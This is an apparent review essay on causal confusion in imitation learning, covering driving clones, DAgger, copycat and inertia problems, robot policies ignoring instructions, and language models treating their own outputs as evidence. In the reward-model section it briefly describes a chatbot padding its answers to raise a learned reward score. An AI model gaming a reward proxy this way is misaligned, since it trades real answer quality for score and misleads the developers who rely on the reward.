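*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings of an expert driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

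In the paper's causal diagram, the previous situation and the previous action affect every feature of the present situation. Only some of these features, such as a pedestrian in the road, affect what the expert does next. The brake light doesn't, but it is still correlated with the expert's next action, because it shows that the expert was braking a moment ago, and the pedestrian is probably still there.

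Suppose a recorded drive lasts 1,000 frames and includes five stops. A model that brakes exactly when the brake light is on makes two errors per stop, one when the expert starts braking but the light hasn't come on yet, and one when the expert has stopped braking but the light hasn't gone out yet. That is 10 errors, or 99% accuracy. The model would score about as well on new recordings of the expert, because the expert's braking would still control the light. Once the model drives, its own braking controls the light. The light is off at the start, so the model doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the model never brakes.

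Turning the light on by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues argue that a clone must predict the expert's response to such interventions correctly to drive robustly on its own. They prove, assuming faithfulness, that a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the situation must have identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested clones, which are models trained to copy an expert's actions, on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some clones also received the previous action as input, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The demonstrations and network designs were the same, and all the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost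 perfectly. Clones without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the clone without it, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in whether their input included the car's recent path.

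| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Wang's group did not attribute the difference to causal confusion, and the collision counts varied widely. But as in Pong, better prediction came with worse performance, in this case at driving.

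### Searching for the true causes

If a situation has n features, there are 2^n candidate sets of causes, since each feature either affects the expert's action or doesn't. MountainCar with the previous action added has 3 features and 8 candidate sets, while Hopper has 14 features and 16,384 sets. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover all the sets. At each training step, the program picks a set at random, replaces every feature outside it with zero, and tells the network which features remain. The network learns to predict the expert's action from those features. After training, choosing a set gives a policy that uses only the features in it.

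The program then has to find the right set, which it can do in two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The program runs a mixture of the policies and picks out the situations where they disagree most about what to do. It asks the expert about these and favours the sets that best predict the answers.
- **Trial runs.** The program picks a set, lets the corresponding policy act for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression over these episodes estimates how much each feature helps or harms, which determines the sets to try next. This makes it unnecessary to test every set.

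In MountainCar and Hopper, both expert queries and trial runs found the true causes, and trial runs recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs recovered the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown and some of it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help. The search for causes also depends on having separate features. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features with a random rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

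Choosing between the sets requires information from interventions. An expert query puts the expert in a situation the program chose, and a trial run replaces the expert's actions with the policy's. De Haan and colleagues also checked whether the demonstrations alone could have identified the causes in MountainCar. Each of the three features carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. Given the previous situation and action, none carried more than 0.03 bits, so a standard independence test would rule out all three as causes. The test would fail because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous position, speed and action, which violates faithfulness. A different method, which used the demonstrations to guess which sets were likely, sped up the early part of the search in MountainCar but made little difference in Hopper.

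### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had already proposed a more general remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An ordinary clone acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the clone reached, and the clone retrains on the old and new data. This cycle repeats many times. In the driving example, the new data would soon include scenes with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off, because the clone had failed to brake. The expert would choose to brake in these scenes, so the light would become a poor predictor of the expert's action.

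DAgger can also reduce the buildup of errors over time. Suppose a clone makes an error with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert visits. In the worst case, one error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes an error at every remaining step. The expected number of errors over T steps can then grow in proportion to T²ε. With DAgger, it grows in proportion to Tε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the clone itself visits. If ε is 0.001 in both cases and T is 100, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1. But if an error does damage that even the expert couldn't repair, DAgger's guarantee on the total damage may be no better than the clone's.

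De Haan and colleagues' search needs fewer answers from the expert than DAgger does, because it only has to choose between existing policies. DAgger took hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But DAgger doesn't require anyone to divide the situation into separate features first.

### Cars that don't restart and clones that repeat themselves

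Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stays stationary the next moment. Clones that received the car's speed learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating, so after stopping at a red light they sometimes never set off again. This failure, which the paper calls the inertia problem, became more common with more training data, and in most scenarios the best clones had trained on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100.

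A partial solution was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

Withholding the speed doesn't solve the problem if the network receives several frames, because it can infer the previous action from how the view has changed. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a model that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only one moment, the one when the light turns green. (A language model's earlier outputs can mislead it in a related way, as the next section describes.)

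To check whether clones repeat themselves, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the average squared error was about an eighth as large for the clones as for the expert. The clones that repeated themselves most tended to earn the lowest rewards, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

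Their remedy uses only the recorded demonstrations. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features, while the clone learns features that prevent this. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the clone can keep information that the two actions share without helping the adversary. For a simulated two-legged walker, the method raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. It did about as well as DAgger with 100 queries in most tasks, but DAgger with 1,000 queries did better. The method did not significantly improve performance when the input consisted of images.

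*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that works with images. One part of the network takes the recent frames and learns to predict only how the expert's action will change. Another part chooses the action from the current frame and the first part's features. Since the change is usually close to zero, repeating the previous action doesn't help predict it. In dense CARLA traffic under training conditions, successful drives rose from 34 to 52 out of 100, compared with 43 for DAgger.

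These methods don't need interaction because the researchers already know which cue is misleading. This knowledge comes from outside the data, as do the assumptions that make causal effects identifiable.

### Wrong causes or unfamiliar situations?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are not causal. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous situation and action as a confounder, but in their experiments nothing that influenced the expert was hidden from the clone. In that case, the expert responds to a situation in the same way whether it arose naturally or somebody set it up. With unlimited data covering every combination of features, a sufficiently flexible clone would learn to ignore the brake light. In the invented drive above, the frames with a pedestrian present and the light still off contain the necessary information,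 but there are only five of them. Real clones have limited data and capacity, so they make a few errors in such frames. Feedback then multiplies these errors, because each wrong action changes what the clone receives next.

Spencer and colleagues repeated similar experiments with larger networks and longer training. In MountainCar, clones scored −105 with the previous action as an input and −108 without it, while the expert scored −100. In a simulated cheetah task, clones scored 4,338 with it and 4,388 without it, while the expert scored 4,515. Including the previous action may have hurt performance more in a simulated walker task, where clones scored 4,451 with it and 5,349 without it, but results varied greatly between runs.

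They conclude that the right remedy depends on the task. If the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, more demonstrations are enough. If it can't, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the clone might reach, a simulator can show which situations the clone reaches, and training can give them more weight. The clone needs a live expert, as in DAgger, only when the expert never visits some of these situations.

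One way to compare the two accounts is to keep adding varied demonstrations while giving the clone everything the expert reacted to. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the extra cue should stop doing harm, as it did in their MountainCar runs. The harm should remain if the expert reacted to something hidden from the clone, and Spencer and colleagues accept that causal confusion is a fair description of that case. The inertia problem, which got worse with more data, fits either account, because the expert in that study was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and the extra hours of driving added little variety.

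Changing the suspected cue in a recording of the expert also helps, because the clone's own errors can't affect the recording. In a similar test, Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the clone chose to keep going, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. An ordinary clone then chose to stop in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for their improved version. Feedback can't explain this, because the clone wasn't driving. However, a frozen history is unfamiliar to the clone, which might account for some of the changes.

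Cloned models therefore rely on the wrong cues even before feedback makes the problem worse. Spencer and colleagues dispute only the explanation for this. The brake light error seems to come from thin data coverage, not hidden confounding, since the combinations that would expose the false cue are rare.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and they can pick up false cues from the scene as well as from past actions.

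Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a model called π0 on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera position A with instruction C, and the other paired position B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera in position A, it carried out instruction C. The demonstrations couldn't show whether the camera position or the instruction determined the action, because the two always changed together.

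Large robot datasets have a similar flaw because they combine many smaller ones, each recorded in one laboratory with its own cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly this ties a relevant factor, such as the instruction, to an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets that share no instructions and no viewpoints, the association on a scale from 0 to 1 is

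4 / (C + 4)

where C measures the variety within the datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, in bits, one for the instructions and one for the viewpoints in each dataset. If each dataset has only one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is perfect. With 16 equally common instructions and 16 equally common viewpoints in each, C is 16 and the association drops to 0.2. Three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes, picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks came from different parts of the collection. The size of the collection evidently didn't prevent the problem (a later section discusses causal confusion as an argument about scaling).

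In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots learned to pack a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. When a test began with a single burger, the robots skipped it and went straight to the fries. As with the brake light, the models treated a result of the expert's earlier action as the reason for the next one.

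Newer models don't ignore language altogether. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured the effect on their predicted actions. Removing the instruction or reversing a direction, such as left to right, had a large effect. Rewording the instruction or naming an object that wasn't there had comparatively little effect. Rewording shouldn't matter, but naming an absent object should, so the models may be relying on the scene to work out which object to handle. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that a model told to move up or down towards a target produced clearly different movements with the usual image, but not without an image. This is weaker evidence, because a missing image is also unlike anything in ordinary training.

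Some remedies use only existing demonstrations. Xing and colleagues modified their training data to break the link between viewpoint and task, which made π0 more reliable in simulation and on a real robot. During training, *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the network's processing with and without the instruction and suppresses visual features that dominate the choice of action. This raised the success rate of real robots in unfamiliar conditions by 52.3 percentage points. Both methods rely on the researchers' knowledge that the instruction should determine the task.

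### A correction module that learns the whole task

Another way to improve a robot is to leave its main model unchanged and train a small module to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the module learns to predict the difference between the operator's action and the main model's. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong et al., November 2026) proves that giving the module the main model's action as an input, which seems natural, reduces the task to behaviour cloning.

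Let b be the main model's action, h the operator's action, and c(b, s) the module's correction in situation s. The module's error is

c(b, s) − (h − b) = [b + c(b, s)] − h

The expression in square brackets is the robot's final action. It can be any function of b and s, because the module can cancel b by subtracting it. So learning the best correction is the same problem as learning the operator's whole action from scratch, however much data there is.

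The theorem doesn't rule out a good result, since a large network with plenty of data might clone the operator well. But the module is small, has only a few corrections to learn from, and must succeed where the much larger main model failed. Guo and colleagues instead give the module the camera images and the robot's state, but only the size of the main model's intended step.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, π0.5 succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself and 95.0% with the correction module. When the module also received the intended action, the success rate fell to 40.0%, and the robot often hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out. On a real robot inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, in 30 trials. Retraining the main model with the same two hours of human work achieved 20.0%.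 Like DAgger, this isn't passive learning, because the corrections are for situations that the robot itself reached.

### False cues in learned rewards

Causal confusion can also affect systems that learn by trial and error, if their reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements. For example, chatbot developers may train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answer they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the preferred answer is also the longer one in 90% of the pairs. A reward model that only measures length will predict people's choices correctly 90% of the time, including on new pairs of the same kind. But the chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers, which makes length a much worse sign of quality.

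In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied causal confusion in simulated control tasks. Even when reward models predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, agents trained on them earned high predicted rewards but low true rewards. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state made the problem worse.

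Developers could apply DAgger's idea to the reward model by asking people to compare the chatbot's new, padded answers. They could also write pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content, so that the reward model learns from examples where someone set the length independently of quality.

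## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

More varied demonstrations can stop a clone from relying on false cues only if the clone receives all the information the expert reacted to. If the expert knew something that the records leave out, a model can learn the records perfectly and still make mistakes when it acts, because it treats its own choices as if a knowledgeable expert had made them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with a game.

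### The prize and the frog

A prize is in one of two boxes, each equally likely, and a frog is in the other. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. A model trained on these records gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Given the expert's choice, it always correctly predicts a prize, with certainty.

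Now the model has to choose a box itself. It can only pick at random, and suppose it picks box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the model updates as it did when watching the expert, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) is 1. P(prize | a) is also 1, which means the model assigns probability 1 to finding a prize whichever box it picks.

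The error comes from the term P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depends on the location of the prize. The model's choice doesn't depend on it. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the term, so P(θ | do(a)) is still ½, and

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The records alone don't justify this second calculation. They contain no frogs, so the model needs information from elsewhere that the wrong box holds one. It also needs information that the prize was in place before anyone chose. If somebody always put the prize in whichever box the expert was about to open, the records would look the same, but a random choice would win every time.

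### Many steps

The false evidence accumulates over repeated choices. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, an agent faces five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge should learn which arm is best only from the payouts. If it also counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, by an extra factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6.

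| Result of one pull | Change in odds if the pull counts as evidence | Change in odds if it counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

So even a failed pull makes the deluded model more confident in the arm. After one failure, the arm's probability rises from 20% to 33% in the model's estimate, when it should fall to about 8%. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. One of three such runs settled on the best arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

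The correct procedure is for the agent to condition on observations and treat its own past actions as interventions. This is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration and reward. The agent samples a hypothesis about θ from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. Early on, its beliefs are spread out, so it tries many arms. As payouts accumulate, its behaviour approaches the expert's, including the expert's mistakes.

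In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds under many settings. The deluded learner matched the expert in some settings. In others it repeated its first, random choice in every later round, and small changes in the settings could switch it from one behaviour to the other. It did better with a worse expert. If the expert above pulled the best arm only 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, a pull would be weaker evidence that the arm was best, and a failed pull would lower the odds on that arm instead of doubling them. A learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

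### Asking for an outcome

Some systems choose actions by using a model to predict which action usually goes with a desired result, such as a win. Ortega and colleagues point out that this can fail in the same way, because assuming the result also changes the probability the model assigns to hidden facts the agent can't influence.

For example, suppose the game has a third box that holds a prize 90% of the time. On half the days, somebody tells the expert which of the first two boxes has the prize, and the expert opens it. On the other days, the expert opens the third box. A model that never gets the tip should always open the third box, but the first two look better in the records because they held a prize every time the expert opened them.

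| How the model chooses | Opens box 1 or 2 | Finds a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 50% | 70% |
| Samples from the actions that went with a prize | 53% | 69% |
| Takes an action with the best record | 100% | 50% |
| Knows the true effects of its actions | 0% | 90% |

In this example, the more strongly the model selects for prizes, the fewer it finds.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that can occur even when no facts about the world are hidden from the model. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart.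 When asked for the first move of a winning game, the model therefore chooses a heart two times out of three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always choose diamonds in the next two rounds and win. It usually starts with a heart because most of the random players who started with a diamond chose a heart later, which the model wouldn't do itself.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The odds that it starts with a diamond are 1 to 2 at first and double with each round of retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on the best strategy in any finite game where the model sees the full state and initially gives every action some chance. They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it for wins against a random opponent. When it moved first, it scored 0.71 per game, counting draws as half, and two rounds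 of retraining raised this to 0.83.

### Correcting the model while it acts

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose training with two kinds of feedback, which they call factual and counterfactual teaching. In factual teaching, the model predicts the next observation, and training compares the prediction with what happened. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts what the expert would do, draws an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of that action, whatever the model did.

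Suppose the game with the frog has two rounds and the prize stays in the same box. The model opens box 1 and finds a frog, and the expert says box 2 is the right choice for the second round. Over many games, the contents of the boxes help the model predict the expert's answers, but its own random choices don't, so it learns not to treat those choices as evidence.

The procedure resembles DAgger, in which an expert also labels situations that the model reached. A clone that already predicts the expert's action distribution exactly would gain little from these labels if it had the same information as the expert, but it needs them when the expert has hidden information.

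A fixed set of demonstrations can't provide them. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. A record in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help either, because the expert knew the prize was there. The model would learn from it that its guesses always succeed. More records wouldn't change this.

A live expert isn't always necessary, though. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually match the expert by practising in the environment, provided that its observations reveal the hidden fact over time and its early mistakes can be undone. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) has the learner explore first to work out the hidden fact from what happens, then uses what it has learned to interpret stored demonstrations. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) builds a causal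 adjustment into algorithms that don't train on the learner's own actions.

The problem disappears if nothing relevant is hidden. If the prize's location is visible, for example, the model gets the same answer whether it treats its choice as evidence or as an intervention. The problem is also negligible when observations clearly reveal the task, as when a camera image shows which of several known games the agent is playing. But a long series of weak clues may not be enough, as Swamy and colleagues' 2,000-round games show, because the false evidence from the agent's own actions grows along with the real evidence.

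Douglas and colleagues measured how far training on a model's own actions reduces the delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in its training data always knew the whole code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. The gap between its predictions and the true results fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure, which means it had mostly stopped expecting to succeed when it wouldn't. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

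The labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added without labels to the text it later trains on, the training will confirm its delusions.

### Language models that build on their own words

Writers know things they leave out of their text. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a person names a paper's author, that is good evidence about who wrote it. If the model treats its own guess the same way, it will continue the text as if Maxwell were the author.

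*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of them.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model's confidence. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden, sometimes adding advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by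 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it gave the model no new information about the city. The model wasn't just copying, because when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in a simple test about even numbers, it corrected the error about three times out of four.

When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared. They take this as a sign of a drive for self-consistency. The simplest form of self-delusion wouldn't produce this result, because a model that treats all text as evidence should also be influenced by answers from other sources.

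Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar asymmetry by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 open models without special training in reasoning had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that a model that reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's would do so in only about 28 when the error was its own. Tsui traces this to the example conversations used to train assistants, which hardly ever show an assistant correcting itself. That would also fit Ortega and colleagues' account. If the assistant's statements in these conversations are nearly always right, a good predictor learns to treat whatever appears in the assistant's turn as correct, even something it has just made up.

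Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. However, these errors were mostly planted. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Most of the errors they missed may have come from a lack of knowledge.

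Models don't always become more confident when they repeatedly build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this over five turns of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell slightly, by 0.032, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's didn't change significantly. The samples were small, and on factual and technical questions the models started at 98% to 100% confidence, which left almost no room for an increase.

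Another test compares a model's predictions before and after it generates extra data. A coherent Bayesian's predictions may change in any single run, but they should stay the same on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 violated this rule in some settings, particularly when they generated long sequences. This fault is different from self-delusion. The model in the frog game passes the test because it becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its average belief stays the same. *Martingale Score* (2025) applied a related test to models' reasoning and found that reasoning tends to entrench a model's initial belief, and that more entrenchment is associated with less accurate forecasts.

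A model's errors can also affect its later work by acting as evidence about the writer instead of the world. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up one number per turn and add it to a running total, then planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the more often a model got turn 100 wrong, even though they scored only whether it added the new number correctly to the previous total. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. As in the card game, the hidden variable may be the skill of whoever is producing the sequence, since a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

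Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing the history also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. The Qwen3 result therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of on-policy training.

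Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured that benefit more directly, in a slot-machine game much like Ortega and colleagues'. They gave Gemma 2 models histories that repeated one action. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning and actions cut its choices of the frequent action from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but didn't eliminate the bias.

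## Learning how to experiment from records of other people's experiments

The expert in the frog game knew where the prize was before choosing a box, and this hidden knowledge misled the clone. But a scientist starting on a new problem chooses the first experiments without knowing the answer, and then draws conclusions that depend on results anyone can read in the lab notes. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a learner that is allowed to act after training can safely copy this kind of expert, and so learn to experiment first and then use the results.

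### The argument in steps

The formal argument concerns a system of n variables connected by a causal graph. Each action sets one variable to a chosen value. The training data are demonstrations on many different graphs. In every demonstration, an expert sets each variable once, then receives a goal and takes the best action for it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The experimenting phase is the same fixed sequence in every demonstration, so a model that has learned the demonstrations will also carry it out on a new graph.
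2. Once it has done so, it has seen the result of setting each variable, which is the information it needs to work out the new graph.
3. The best action for the goal depends only on those results. Choosing it is an ordinary prediction problem, and the demonstrations contain many solved examples.

This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the facts about the new graph come from the learner's own interventions after training.

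The argument shows that success is possible, but a trained network may still fail. Suppose D never affects E in any training graph. Setting D is then never the best way to raise E, so a model that has learned "never use D to raise E" fits every demonstration as well as one that has learned to check what D did. As with the two coins, more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two, so the only way to find out which policy a network learns is to train one and test it.

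### A cause missing from every training graph

Lampinen and colleagues ran that experiment with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new graph with new strengths of influence. The agent had five steps to experiment, and in each it set one variable to 4 or −4. Then it received a variable to maximise. It saw every variable's value before and after each action. The expert in the demonstrations began with a random variable, worked through the rest in order and chose the sign at random. The agent was a transformer with enough memory to cover the whole episode, and it learned from the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, never seeing the same episode twice.

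D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 possible training graphs, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E, and the best variable to set was either D itself or one that affected E through D. Acting on its own, the agent earned close to the highest possible reward in both cases.

Simple rules can also earn a good reward in this task, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules:

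- repeat the experiment that gave the goal variable its highest value;
- repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, with the sign reversed if the goal variable fell;
- set the variable whose correlation with the goal gives the steepest slope;
- do the same after controlling for all the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any rule's. An invented example shows how the first two rules can fail. In these graphs, a negative total is divided by five before it becomes a variable's value. Suppose E's total is 1.5 times A plus 0.5 times B, without noise. If the agent tests A at −4, the total is −6 and E falls only to −1.2. If it also tests B at 4, E rises to 2. Both rules then choose B, but setting A to 4 would raise E to 6.

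With 428 possible training graphs instead of 1,277, the agent did less well on new graphs, and with 195 it did badly and showed signs of overfitting. This fits the worry about "never use D to raise E", because a network trained on few graphs can apparently learn which variables worked in training instead of learning to read the results. Agents trained only on linear graphs still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on non-linear ones.

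Although passive training had taught it how to find causes, the agent also needed interventional data from each new system, which it got by experimenting at test time. When the researchers replaced its experiments with samples from the undisturbed system, in both training and testing, it did much worse, though better than with no samples at all.

A second experiment had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. The agent received a list of the five, and the expert in the demonstrations tested only those. At test time, the list contained combinations that had never occurred in training. The agent learned to test each listed variable once and ignore the others, then used the results to reach its goal. This is a modest kind of experimental design, because the agent was told which variables to test, and choosing them is often the hardest decision for a scientist.

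### Explanations as a cure for confounded data

The next tasks used images. A room contains objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. It can use a magic wand to make one object unique in shape, for example, and see whether picking it up earns a reward. After three such trials, it loses the wand and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature.

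During training, the network had to predict both the expert's actions and sentences explaining the results, such as that shape was the feature that mattered and that the object was the only square one. Agents trained this way could handle new combinations of features and harder layouts in which changing one object makes a different object unique. Agents trained without the sentences learned and generalised much less well.

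The sentences had the clearest effect in the perfectly confounded version, which had no experiments and in which the rewarded object was always unique in all three features. At test time, each feature had a different unique object. Agents that had learned to predict sentences about shape almost always chose the object with the unique shape, and agents that had learned to predict sentences about texture almost always chose the one with the unique texture, although the rewards didn't favour either feature.

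A likely reason is that the network computes both the action and the sentence from the same internal state. The network can predict a sentence about shape only if that state represents which object has the unique shape, and its choice of action can then easily come to depend on that information.

An explanation of this kind plays the same role as the assumptions that make a causal effect identifiable, and if it is false, it likewise misleads the learner without any sign of the error. An agent trained on explanations about shape would keep choosing by shape even if only texture earned a reward. The explanations in human writing therefore help a language model only to the extent that they are correct.

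### A language model trained only to predict text

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It was a base model, so any skill at this task came from its training to predict text and from the prompt. The researchers described the objects in words and gave the model options for which object and which feature to change. They took the option the model rated as the most likely continuation of the text as its choice.

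The prompt contained four complete games. The feature that mattered in these games was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test game it was the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature when the example games included explanations and step-by-step reasoning and it wrote its own in the test game. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar features but did not generalise to the new one. Explanations and reasoning each helped on their own, and results were most reliable with both. The model still scored far above the 25% expected by chance when the final choice included an unexpected fourth object.

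The experiments required little invention because the example games always tested colour, then shape, then texture, and a model could copy that order. When texture was the held-out feature, every example included a texture test that failed, and the model had to recognise what it meant when the test succeeded. In another version, the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, so with texture held out, the examples contained no texture test. Performance on texture then fell drastically. Chinchilla could therefore draw the right conclusion from a result it had never seen, but its performance is weaker evidence that it could decide which experiments to try.

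### Why earlier clones failed

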